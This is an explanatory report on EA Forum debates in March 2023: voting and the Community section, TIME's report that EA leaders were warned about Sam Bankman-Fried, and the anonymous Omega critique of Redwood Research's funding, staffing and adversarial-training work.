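# The EA Forum in March 2023: FTX warnings, GPT-4 and the pause letter

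## The EA Forum and its readers in early 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and charity evaluators in the United States. Its members first focused on cheap, well-tested health programmes in poor countries. Many later turned to the welfare of farmed animals and to catastrophes that could kill very large numbers of people, such as pandemics or advanced AI that escapes human control. By 2023 EA donors were funding much of the independent research on AI safety, and many of the researchers came from the movement.

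The EA Forum is the movement's public discussion site, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that also organises EA conferences. In 2023 CEA was a project of Effective Ventures (EV), the legal parent of several EA organisations, so the Forum's staff worked for a body whose boards included some of the leaders under criticism that spring. In *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*, Lizka, Phadke and Clifford (2023) put the Forum's readership at a little under 10,000 people a month, of whom between 1,000 and 3,000 wrote a post or a comment.

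### Posts, votes and accounts

Anyone with an account can publish a post, which may be a long research report or a two-line question. A linkpost links to a page on another website so that Forum users can discuss it. The threads on TIME's report about Sam Bankman-Fried and on the AI pause letter were both linkposts.

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the weighted total is the item's karma. A post's karma and recency determine how high it appears on the front page. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the current scale, on which an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma, and a "strong" vote counts for one to sixteen points. One strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma adds ten points, as much as ordinary upvotes from ten newcomers. Howard (2025) objected in *Poll* that this weighting feeds groupthink, because people who hold the dominant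 views collect karma from those who share them and so gain more power over later votes.

Comments also have a separate agreement vote, which doesn't affect karma. Posts in 2023 had only a karma score, but the EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* still advises users not to give a strong upvote merely because they agree with an opinion and want others to see it first. How many users follow that advice is unknown.

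Users may write under their real names or pseudonyms, and one person may have several accounts. The guide's current wording forbids voting on the same post from two accounts, using several accounts to repeat one opinion, and revealing an anonymous user's real name. A ban applies to the person, not just the account.

How far to believe an unnamed accuser was already a sensitive subject in March. In *The Ethics of Posting*, published on 9 March, Sarah Levin distinguished a lasting pseudonym, which builds up a reputation, from a "burner", an account opened for one purpose and then dropped. Levin thought the writer's identity hardly mattered for abstract arguments, since a reader can check a criticism of someone's statistics without knowing who made it. Reports about people and workplaces are harder to assess, because the details that would let others check them often expose the writer too. Levin,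 who was using a pseudonymous account, wanted readers to treat burner accusations as at most a lead for named people to investigate.

Several commenters disagreed. One said an unsigned accusation could lead two people who had each seen something odd to recognise the pattern, speak up, and prompt a respected insider to investigate. Levin asked for an example of this happening. Another commenter offered one, but Levin replied that insiders had known who the accusers were, which makes it a poor example of a truly anonymous accusation working.

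The moderators' position was fairly close to Levin's. On 7 February Lizka Vaintrob, then on CEA's Forum staff, posted *An update to our policies on revealing personal information on the Forum* (Lizka, 2023). She asked users to check rumours before sharing them and reserved the right to remove ones that might be false and could seriously damage a reputation. One reader, Ben Millwood, replied that more rumours would have helped in both the FTX scandal and the recent complaints of sexual harassment. On 23 March Lizka added that moderators would start replying to anonymous accusations that came without evidence or corroboration, to remind readers that anyone could have written them.

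### FTX and the money behind AI safety

Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous donor. He had taken up EA as a student, co-founded the crypto trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 with EA staff and investors, and later founded the exchange FTX, where customers kept money and cryptocurrency. In early November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's wealth was a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not pay them because billions of dollars of those deposits had gone to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with roughly $8 billion of customers' money missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

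The exchange's grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund, had opened only that February. By September it had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety, pandemic prevention and building the EA movement. It committed some of this money through more than a hundred outside people with their own budgets. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy. Some grantees never received money the fund had promised, and others worried that the bankruptcy estate would claim back what they had already spent.

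This hit AI safety groups hard because they had few other sources of funding. Governments and universities spent little on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and AI companies mostly paid for research by their own staff. Independent labs therefore turned to EA donors. The largest was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For less than nine months, the Future Fund had looked like a second source of comparable size.

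Forum users were also arguing about two controversies besides FTX. In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a public subject, apologised for an email from the 1990s in which he had used a racial slur and asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Users argued about both the email and the apology. On 3 February TIME published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in EA circles. Both arguments continued in March. On 4 March an account called BostromAnonAccount demanded that Bostrom step down as director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On 7 March another user started a thread, which drew 137 comments, about a Bloomberg article on abuse in the neighbouring rationalist community.

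The main events of the rest of the month were these:

- **14 March:** OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model.
- **15 March:** TIME reported that EA leaders had received repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried years before FTX failed.
- **29 March:** A user posted the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
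- **31 March:** An anonymous account named Omega published a critique of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab that Open Philanthropy mainly funded.

### Scores and comments

The Forum's archive lists every surviving post with its score and number of comments, which gives a rough first measure of what users cared about. Of the about fifty posts published in the last three days of March, roughly half have 30 points or fewer and only seven passed 200. Four of those seven dealt directly with FTX, Redwood or a halt to AI training.

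The table lists the threads on the month's events alongside two posts praising the movement, Michelle Hutchinson's "Why I love effective altruism" and Peter Wildeford's "EA is three radical ideas I want to protect".

| Post | Date (March 2023) | Score | Comments | Comments per 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Bostrom to step down | 4 | 79 | 94 | 119 |
| Thread on TIME's FTX report | 15 | 241 | 175 | 73 |
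| Omega's critique of Redwood | 31 | 339 | 90 | 27 |
| "GPT-4 is out" thread | 14 | 84 | 18 | 21 |
| Pause letter | 29 | 220 | 38 | 17 |
| "Why I love effective altruism" | 1 | 411 | 12 | 3 |
| "EA is three radical ideas I want to protect" | 27 | 653 | 16 | 2 |

Wildeford's post has by far the highest score here and almost the fewest comments. The TIME thread has just over a third as many points but eleven times as many comments, and the demand for Bostrom's resignation has more comments than points. The highest-scoring posts were therefore not always the most discussed, and anyone who judged the Forum by them alone would have thought the community fairly contented.

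The vote and comment counts come from copies of the archive made well after March 2023, so they may include late votes and comments. The TIME thread had 159 comments on 21 March and 175 in the later copy, so most of that discussion took place within six days. A score is upvotes minus downvotes, so fifty upvotes and thirty downvotes of equal weight give the same total as twenty upvotes and no downvotes, even though only the first post divided its readers. A vote on a linkpost may be for the linked page, for the user who shared it, or for the idea that people should discuss it. Scores therefore show approval and attention at most. The pause letter's 220 points are not a count of Forum users who wanted a pause, and the TIME thread's 241 are not evidence that the report was accurate. A long thread may also be the work of a few persistent people.

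### The separate section for community posts

A post's position on the front page affected who saw it, and the Forum's staff were changing where posts appeared in the same weeks. The ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the EA community, though community posts received less than a third of all karma. Staff explained that a technical post on animal welfare interests only some readers, while nearly everyone is interested in a quarrel about the movement and feels qualified to vote on it. High karma then keeps the post near the top, where it collects more.

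On 10 February Lizka and colleagues announced a test that would last about a month. Moderators would tag posts that mattered mainly to the EA community itself, rather than to a field of research or an outside organisation. Tagged posts would move from the main list to a "Community" section lower on the front page, which would show three at a time, and comments on them would no longer appear in the front page's feed of recent discussion. Authors could not remove the tag. Readers could restore the old arrangement in their settings, though staff knew from experience that few people change them.

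Many users welcomed this, some with evident relief. A commenter called howdoyousay? was torn. They argued that if people kept being drawn to posts about the community, this showed what troubled them, and that moving the conversation elsewhere could make them feel silenced. Another commenter worried that criticism of EA would get second-class treatment.

Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)* on 21 March, six days after the TIME story. They had at least 20 interviews with users and 45 survey responses, which they described as overwhelmingly positive. In Lizka's later breakdown, 73 per cent of respondents rated the change above the middle of a seven-point scale and 16 per cent below it. Engagement had fallen 7 per cent from the previous month across the whole Forum and 8 per cent on Community posts. Staff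 concluded that important conversations were continuing, citing the TIME thread as an example, and kept the section. They also collapsed it by default, so readers who had never opened it had to click to see Community posts on the front page.

Forum staff had considered exempting organisations' announcements and progress reports from the Community label. Lizka and colleagues rejected the idea because it would have favoured posts by organisations over posts criticising them.

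The test was a weak experiment. Joshua Blake pointed out in the comments that comparing figures from before and after a change cannot show what caused the difference. To find the cause, staff would have had to give some users the new layout and others the old one over the same period. JP Addison, a developer on the team, replied that they had been tempted to test one specific change that way, but not the whole redesign, which ran to 4,500 lines of code. Ben Millwood noticed that users were said to like the section because it stopped them wasting time on community disputes, yet staff were reassuring everyone that the time spent on those disputes had not fallen. Both could be true if people were reading the same amount and enjoying it more, but the published figures don't show that. The team had also made no concrete predictions beforehand, which Lizka regretted in two footnotes.

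Lizka later thought that engagement with Community posts had almost certainly gone down after all, though a shortage of big news might have been the reason. In a comment under *The 'community' tag is problematic*, the former staff member who had written the tagging guidance denied that the section was created to separate out posts on the FTX scandal, and recalled fearing at the time that it would suppress useful criticism. The March figures can't show whether it did. The TIME thread passed 150 comments while in the section, so posts there could clearly still draw long disputes, but the archive would not show what criticism readers had missed.

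Sarah Cheng, who took over the Forum's team in 2024, wrote in *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025) that usage had declined steadily since early 2023, and was still asking whether the Community section fulfilled its purpose. On leaving CEA, Cheng estimated in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that the site now gets the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff. Cheng also wrote there that "drama" brought in the most engagement and produced the worst comment sections.

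## Documents and testimony: the warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* drew on interviews with seven people, emails between senior EA figures, and a document that Alameda's managers wrote in 2018 to prepare for a confrontation with Bankman-Fried. Most of the sources were anonymous. The main exception was Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at Alameda.

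The report named three people who had received warnings. Will MacAskill is the Oxford philosopher who co-founded CEA and recruited Bankman-Fried to the movement in 2013. Nick Beckstead, also a philosopher, went on to run the FTX Future Fund. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

### The April 2018 split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried co-founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been CEA's chief executive. They planned to give half the profits to EA causes. Two EA donors supplied the early capital. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

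Within months the managers had turned against Bankman-Fried. Bouscal told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had, while Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades. He also did not distinguish between the firm's own funds and the money it traded with. Three former employees said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Two people said he had registered himself as sole owner, although early executives believed they had agreed to give him 40 per cent.

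In early April 2018, four managers called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. In their planning document, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor performance. They also wrote: "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They offered to buy him out if he resigned and threatened to leave if he didn't. He walked out without answering and refused the next day. All four managers then quit, along with about half of the 30 employees.

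The document dates from 2018, so hindsight about FTX can't have influenced it. But the managers who wrote it were trying to remove their boss and had every reason to put the case strongly. TIME doesn't report that MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky ever saw it, so it shows what Alameda's managers believed but not how much of that reached the three leaders.

The split was already public. Fortune (2022) had quoted a statement Mac Aulay made days after FTX failed, saying that she and several others left in April 2018. The venture investor Alexander Pack told the magazine that Alameda had lost around $15 million through a series of trading errors, and that its executives took months to disclose them. TIME added the claim that the movement's leaders had heard about the trouble at the time.

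### What the leaders heard

At least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, according to emails that TIME reviewed and four people familiar with the conversations. TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay raised Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, his manoeuvring for full control of the company and his relationships with staff. One person wrote in an email that they had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness directly with MacAskill, who dismissed them as "rumor". That email is probably the best evidence against MacAskill, because it was written years before FTX collapsed by someone describing their own conversation with him.

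The evidence for Bouscal's most damaging claim is weaker. She told TIME that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. Bouscal was with Mac Aulay in Stockholm airport during the call, but she was reporting an impression from talking to Mac Aulay, a close friend and former partner, straight afterward. One Forum commenter found the claim alarming but pointed out that a great deal depended on the word "basically".

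The case against Karnofsky is even weaker. He wrote in the Forum thread that he couldn't remember Mac Aulay contacting him and had found no sign of it in his email, but that he wasn't confident it hadn't happened.

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation that EV had commissioned from the law firm Mintz. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) wrote that he had a blog post ready in March 2023, but that Mintz thought it might influence other witnesses. As he recalled it, the firm said the draft came close to making it consider resigning. Forum users therefore heard nothing from MacAskill that spring while they argued about what he had known.

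MacAskill's account, when it came, differed from TIME's on what he had been told. He said that people who left Alameda had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return. A commenter noticed that these criticisms all concerned competence, whereas TIME's sources said they had warned MacAskill about dishonesty, and asked him whether he had heard ethical complaints too. The answer matters because a bad manager may still be a trustworthy donor.

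The two accounts also differ on why Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019. TIME reported that EA leaders were debating his place there by the end of 2018, and that CEA ran an internal investigation the following year, part of which MacAskill conducted. MacAskill recalled asking an Alameda investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave and being told there was no need. A CEA employee later suggested that he step down, partly because he brought no special skills and partly because CEA now employed people who had left Alameda unhappy with him. He agreed to leave in mid-2019, when CEA began to reform the board. Oliver Habryka, who ran the Berkeley organisation Lightcone and had looked into Alameda independently, had never heard of an internal investigation, but thought the rest of TIME's account was basically correct.

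### Ordinary startup trouble

Nathan Young, who started the Forum thread, wrote that Bankman-Fried's early conduct had not been above normal levels for the head of a fast-growing business. He compared it with stories about the founders of Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Bouscal answered him directly:

> This was not a normal startup, and these were not normal startup problems.

She added that those who left had plenty of startup experience and had made the same point at the time. Another commenter replied that an outsider, such as a philosopher, hearing about Alameda might still reasonably have thought that most startups were like this, since press reports from before 2018 had accused Facebook's founder of stealing the idea for the company and forcing out a partner. Bouscal maintained that Alameda's problems were different in kind. Young had been confident that Bankman-Fried's behaviour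 was unexceptional, but the exchange left Young unsure.

Bouscal's best argument was the number of people who had left. She had told TIME that MacAskill treated the matter as one person's word against another's, even though all the other EA veterans at Alameda had quit over the same worries. A reader pointed out an exception, Caroline Ellison, who stayed and later ran Alameda. Bouscal conceded that she had overstated this, but noted that Ellison was only 23 at the time. Even so, a personal quarrel between two founders does not easily explain why four managers and half the staff left together.

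On 20 March, West (2023), another of those who had left, described about three months at Alameda in early 2018 in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*. West wrote that the chief executive never prepared for their one-to-one meetings and played video games during conversations. West also recalled that the firm made less money in that time than it would have made by buying and holding bitcoin.

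West nevertheless thought TIME's account was too negative. One of its sources claimed that Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy anyone who spoke against him, but he had been fine with West advising recruits not to join, and West's severance agreement didn't forbid criticism of the firm. Alameda also paid West in cash for an informally agreed share in the company, even though West had left before signing any papers for it. West was at least 80 per cent confident that the dispute over ownership was more complicated than TIME implied.

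West had lost a lot by joining Alameda and blamed Bankman-Fried for it, so West had little reason to flatter him. However, West worked for CEA and became its interim managing director within weeks. Bankman-Fried's fair treatment of one departing employee also doesn't show that he never threatened another.

Later accounts disagree about what caused the split. Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* (2023) traced it to about $4 million that Alameda had misplaced and that Bankman-Fried refused to disclose to investors. West checked the agenda for the resignation meeting and found no such item. Some of those who left may still have cared about the missing money, but it was evidently not the managers' main complaint.

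### Predicting fraud, withholding trust and giving praise

Some of the argument arose because readers disagreed about what TIME was alleging. West took the article to mean that leaders had information from which they could have predicted disaster. A commenter called ESRogs objected that it was really criticizing MacAskill and others for promoting a man they should have avoided. Another, Ubuntu, thought it was trying to insinuate that they had known about the fraud. These are separate charges, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

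The evidence is weakest for the charge that leaders could have foreseen the fraud. TIME reported that none of those who complained had warned of specific crimes and that no early employee foresaw a fraud of this scope. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, after the walkout. Habryka replied that many former employees had feared a huge explosion of some kind, or something fairly fraudulent, but nobody could have concluded from such a broad fear that customers' deposits were at risk.

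Later events also seemed to prove the early critics wrong. According to MacAskill, they had expected Alameda to fail, but it then appeared to make a fortune. The investor closest to the dispute kept some money in the firm. Several former employees later traded on FTX or accepted Future Fund money, and one wrote privately that Bankman-Fried had "comprehensively won" their main disagreements. A commenter dismissed this evidence, arguing that people had a financial reason to stay on good terms with FTX. That objection is fair for the grants but weaker for people who kept their own savings on the exchange, because they stood to lose them.

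Outsiders with more access also missed the fraud, but this excuses EA leaders less than it seems to. Ivy Mazzola, replying to West, found that FTX's auditors had not been hired to examine its internal controls. She also quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and so have little reason to look hard for fraud. A charity has more to lose than these investors because it risks its reputation when it vouches for a donor.

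The charge that they knew enough to distrust him is much better supported. It requires only that they had heard credible complaints about his honesty, and TIME had several sources and at least one email showing that they had. A few people also had newer worries by 2021. One commenter, checking old prediction logs, found a November 2021 estimate of a 10 per cent yearly risk that FTX customers would lose funds, through hacks or bad investments rather than fraud. The same commenter had told someone else about several warning signs, but later found that they had forgotten most of them.

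A commenter named Lilly pointed out that charities often accept gifts from dubious people, and she was unsure whether Bankman-Fried's money should have been refused. But she couldn't understand why anyone who had heard these warnings had "put this guy on a pedestal".

Other users asked for examples, and TIME had two good ones. In 2022 MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" on a podcast, and when Elon Musk asked by text whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried as a possible investor in Twitter, he answered, "Very much so!" One defender pointed out that the texts were a private introduction between two rich acquaintances. MacAskill later said that he had wanted only to put the two in touch, and that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a profitable investment. But the podcast was public, and in the texts MacAskill still vouched for Bankman-Fried despite having been warned about him. The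 leaders' defence on this charge is poor, because they didn't have to praise a donor and could have stopped without proof of a crime.

In remarks that Lizka (2023) collected in *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX* on 24 March, Karnofsky said he had had some concerns about Bankman-Fried but hadn't thought them his responsibility, since Open Philanthropy had no formal tie to him or FTX. He now wished he had noticed how closely the public was coming to associate Bankman-Fried with EA, and had asked whether the movement should distance itself. Before the collapse, though, he had begun to think that Open Philanthropy should trust its own intuitions more, because FTX's associates seemed to be succeeding with a less cautious style.

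### The December survey

The research group Rethink Priorities published *FTX Community Response Survey Results* on the same day as TIME's story, using answers it had gathered with CEA in December 2022. Satisfaction with the EA community had fallen by a small but statistically significant amount, but average sentiment was still positive. Around half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the organisations that build the movement, their leaders, and the community and its norms.

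A commenter on *FTX Community Response Survey Results* compared answers to the statement "I want the community to look very different". Highly engaged respondents agreed slightly less than mildly engaged ones, averaging around 3.7 on a seven-point scale compared with around 4.2.

Rethink Priorities had attached the FTX questions to the regular EA Survey. *Announcing FTX Community Response Survey* said that using one questionnaire would save respondents time, raise the response rate and supply demographic data for the analysis. But a commenter on the results observed that people who had left the movement in disgust were unlikely to fill in its survey, and their absence would make the remaining community look more satisfied. The answers also predate TIME's article by three months, so they cover how people who still identified with EA felt about the collapse but not how they reacted to the news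 that their leaders had received warnings.

### Boards, donors and offices

Many users wanted MacAskill and Beckstead to leave EV's boards. One commenter argued that only MacAskill should leave, saying that Beckstead had helped repair a badly run CEA in 2018 and 2019, had not promoted Bankman-Fried, and would be hard to replace.

Jack Lewars disputed the claim about replacements. He had recruited about 20 very good board members for charities and had never run an open search that failed to find qualified people. He thought EA organisations had trouble finding them because they looked only among well-known insiders, and ended up with plenty of philosophers and no lawyers or accountants.

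A commenter, Jason, proposed a nine-member board with six people chosen mainly for their commitment to EA and three for business skills. He reasoned that a board's values are roughly those of its middle member, while its legal knowledge is that of its one or two best-informed members, so three experts could supply the knowledge without taking control. Jonas V preferred three people with a deep understanding of the mission, who he thought would be more engaged and choose better successors. Another commenter warned that a board has complete legal control of a charity, and that fewer than 5,000 people belonged to the EA community, most without management experience.

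Defenders of the existing boards were probably right that a lawyer would not have uncovered the fraud. But the British charity regulator had opened a statutory inquiry into EV's UK charity after FTX failed, and one commenter took the rarity of such inquiries as a sign of weak governance. Even without predicting a crime, a trustee with experience of donor complaints might have insisted on a written record of the 2018 warnings and a decision about them.

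West wanted donors checked by default, before anyone had noticed warning signs. CEA already had some checks of this kind. In February 2021, after an earlier crypto donor got into legal trouble, it announced that an outside firm would research everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. Jason doubted that a standard check was enough for gifts of tens of millions, especially when people with direct knowledge had brought complaints to the charity.

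He also suggested, under West's post, that leaders who suspected Bankman-Fried could have asked other large donors to promise to repay his grants if the money turned out to come from fraud. Few donors would have agreed to that cheaply. As Jason remarked elsewhere, failing to find such insurance at an acceptable price would itself have been informative.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours, published "My updates after FTX", a long list of conclusions he had and hadn't drawn from the previous six months. He also said 80,000 Hours had made a mistake by publicly affiliating itself with Bankman-Fried as much as it did. One reader asked the charity to also admit that it had put out wrong information about Bankman-Fried, and another thought any honest retrospective should say whether its leaders had heard the warnings since 2018.

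Habryka and Ben Pace went further, and on 24 March Lightcone closed the Berkeley offices where 40 to 80 people from the EA, rationalist and AI safety communities had worked in most weeks. The offices cost about $116,000 a month, and the two were no longer sure that expanding and speeding up the community indiscriminately did good. Karnofsky similarly said in his collected comments that he now valued community building less, because one of its biggest apparent successes had turned out to be "a harm story".

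One reader of those comments welcomed them as a first step, along with the reasons for closing the offices and a recent conference talk by Toby Ord, another of the movement's founding philosophers. The reader still wanted MacAskill and Beckstead to speak and to commit to specific changes. The reader was also no longer sure about staying involved in EA.

### The investigation and the courts

Mintz finished its investigation by December 2023. EV announced that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees and the leaders of its projects, had known about the criminal fraud. EV did not publish the full report. The finding addressed the most serious suspicion about EV's leaders, but the announcement did not cover what warnings they received, whether they should have distrusted Bankman-Fried, or why they kept praising him. Users commenting on MacAskill's 2024 post were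 still asking for a broader inquiry whose evidence outsiders could judge.

EV also agreed in December 2023 to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. MacAskill and Beckstead have left its boards, and EV decided to turn its projects, including CEA, into independent organisations.

The jury had found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. He appealed, arguing among other things that the judge had unfairly kept jurors from hearing evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay its customers. The federal appeals court in New York heard the appeal in November 2025.

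## Outside evaluation: the Omega critique of Redwood Research

The TIME report had left many Forum users wanting closer scrutiny of EA institutions. On 31 March an anonymous account called Omega published a long critique of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab in Berkeley. The critique dealt with the money Redwood had received, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund had promised Redwood another $6.6 million, which it lost when the fund collapsed.

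*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* introduced its authors as two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior, and others who knew the Bay Area community well. They thought signing their names would be "professionally unwise", and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. They planned to cover labs that had received more than $10 million a year, but left out OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety organisation, because others had already criticised both. Redwood only just passed the threshold, and only because about a third of its money paid for Constellation, the office it ran for AI safety and EA organisations.

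Anyone could check the grants, staff histories and papers that Omega cited. Some of its reviewers had also seen unpublished Redwood research. Omega based its section on the workplace on conversations with current and former staff and with people who had spent time at Constellation, and withheld details that might identify them. *Critiques of Redwood Research*, a linkpost on LessWrong, sorted the complaints under four headings: too few senior machine-learning staff, little communication with other researchers, underwhelming output and a bad work culture.

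### Senior staff and the injury project

Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which Omega considered comparable to having just finished a PhD. Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had worked for three years as a software engineer and two years at MIRI, which did little machine learning. Nate Thomas, the chief executive, had a doctorate in physics. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, had much more experience, but they advised Redwood only part-time. Omega partly blamed this lack of experience for at least two changes of research direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs.

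Steinhardt replied that Shlegeris was a stronger researcher than most people with machine-learning PhDs, though weaker at experiments, and some of Omega's contributors changed their minds about him. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, said he would rate four years at a top AI lab well above a new doctorate. Another commenter found the complaint hard to act on because the whole field was short of senior researchers. Daniel Filan answered that people deciding whether to fund or join Redwood could still act on it.

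Omega's main example of the damage was an early project on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on those inputs. Redwood wanted a language model that would continue a story without ever describing an injury. It used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because people can usually recognise an injury but would struggle to define one in code. A second model, the classifier, judged each continuation and rejected any that described an injury. People searched for passages that the classifier misjudged, and Redwood trained it further on those.

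The purpose of this work was to achieve a very low failure rate. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Redwood's Ziegler explained that a system may behave perfectly during training and still fail afterwards, even if its trainers judged every answer correctly. One such failure could be disastrous if the system controlled something important.

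In September 2022 Redwood's staff wrote that they "fell well short of that target". They still found injuries when they sampled prompts at random, without any attack. Omega called this failure "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make image classifiers robust. On RobustBench, a standard test, the best system classified fewer than half of the images correctly after an attacker made barely visible changes to them. Redwood's task was harder because its attackers could write any text. Omega thought Redwood could have saved much of the time and money by reading more and talking to some specialists.

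Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood on the later experiments, objected that one could tell such a story about any ambitious project after it failed. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects for the same reason. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but pursued two ambitious goals at once, and then spent several months on approaches it should have abandoned after one or two. He also said the team had been stuck for weeks on something equivalent to a known problem, partly because it didn't know the literature, which supports Omega's complaint about reading.

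Thomas said the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting, and that its mistakes were of a different kind. Omega replied to Steinhardt that it had never meant to criticise the choice of problem, and rewrote the passage to make this clear.

The commenter Dan H thought Omega had picked the wrong comparison, and pointed to work at Meta and elsewhere on text that people had written to fool a model. Thomas agreed. He recalled fooling Meta's model by hand in about ten minutes, but said he needed Redwood's special tools to fool Redwood's classifier. This is weak evidence because it was an informal trial by the head of one of the two labs, but it suggests that the project achieved more than a comparison with image classifiers implies.

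### Research that stayed inside Redwood

Redwood listed six research projects on its website, and academic conferences had accepted papers from two of them. It had posted much of the rest only on the Alignment Forum, which few researchers outside the AI safety community read. Omega also understood that Redwood had never shared much of its research outside the organization.

Thomas considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most important work. It is a method for testing an explanation of how a neural network produces its answers. Researchers replace the internal signals that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the network still behaves the same way. Redwood had published the method only as forum posts. Omega thought a proper paper would have reached more people who could find faults in the method or build on it, and estimated that writing up the work takes 10 to 20 per cent of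 a project's time. Nanda thought that serious academic publication takes more. He also thought that most academic work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, had little relevance to the largest models.

Another commenter, FayLadybug, feared that if Redwood published more without doing more research, it would just publish worse research. Omega's evidence partly supports this, because its reviewers had found the unpublished work generally weaker than the published work. But weak or negative results can still help other labs avoid dead ends, and a short write-up would be enough for that. Around the same time, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, argued that researchers should keep interpretability results private if those results would help companies build more powerful AI. Omega believed that this concern didn't influence Redwood's decisions.

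Omega also suggested that Redwood could get by without publishing because Open Philanthropy already knew its plans through personal contact. A funder without such contacts would have needed papers to judge the lab.

### What $21 million bought

Redwood had received just over $21 million since its founding in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave $20 million in two grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1.27 million. The first $10 million arrived when the lab had little track record beyond its founders' reputations.

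Omega compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment lab at the University of California, Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year. Redwood's $21 million over two years comes to about $10.5 million a year, or 3.5 times as much. Omega did not think Redwood's output was 3.5 times better, but the ratio falls to about 2.3 without the roughly $7 million that paid for Constellation.

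| Lab | Funding per year | Multiple of CHAI's | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood with Constellation | about $10.5 million | 3.5 | 6 to 15 |
| Redwood without Constellation | about $7 million | 2.3 | 6 to 15 |
| CHAI | about $3 million | 1 | 24, about half of them on catastrophic AI risk |

Omega thought the headcounts made Redwood look better, since Redwood and CHAI had about the same number of people working on catastrophic risk and might be expected to produce similar amounts of work. But Redwood also looks expensive per researcher. Excluding Constellation, it received about $700,000 a year for each of the ten researchers it had in March 2023, while CHAI received $125,000 for each of its 24. Pay explains only part of the gap. A fairly junior Redwood engineer earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for a Berkeley PhD student.

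These figures show what Redwood had received, not what it had spent, and a ratio of budgets can't measure the quality of research. The figures also include the cost of Redwood's training programmes, but the comparison of research leaves out what those programmes produced. A member of ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that three of its employees and two people on work trials there had come through the programmes, though she noted that she was socially close to Redwood's staff.

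To assess the quality of Redwood's research, Omega picked what it considered Redwood's best paper, which traced how a small language model predicts the name that completes a sentence. Omega judged the paper no more impressive than a study Nanda led as an independent researcher, or another by two PhD students. Nanda was flattered but called the argument unfair, and thought causal scrubbing was probably as good as the paper Omega had chosen.

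Nuño Sempere pointed out that even if two cheap projects had turned out as well as Redwood's best, it didn't follow that anyone could have bought better research with $20 million, because the field may not have been short of money. Omega admitted that it should have been more explicit about this and suggested some alternatives, such as twenty one-year grants of $100,000 to early-career researchers, with more money for those who did well. It also estimated that Redwood could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million. Thomas pointed out that the $20 million figure wrongly included Constellation, and Omega changed the post to recommend $14 million.

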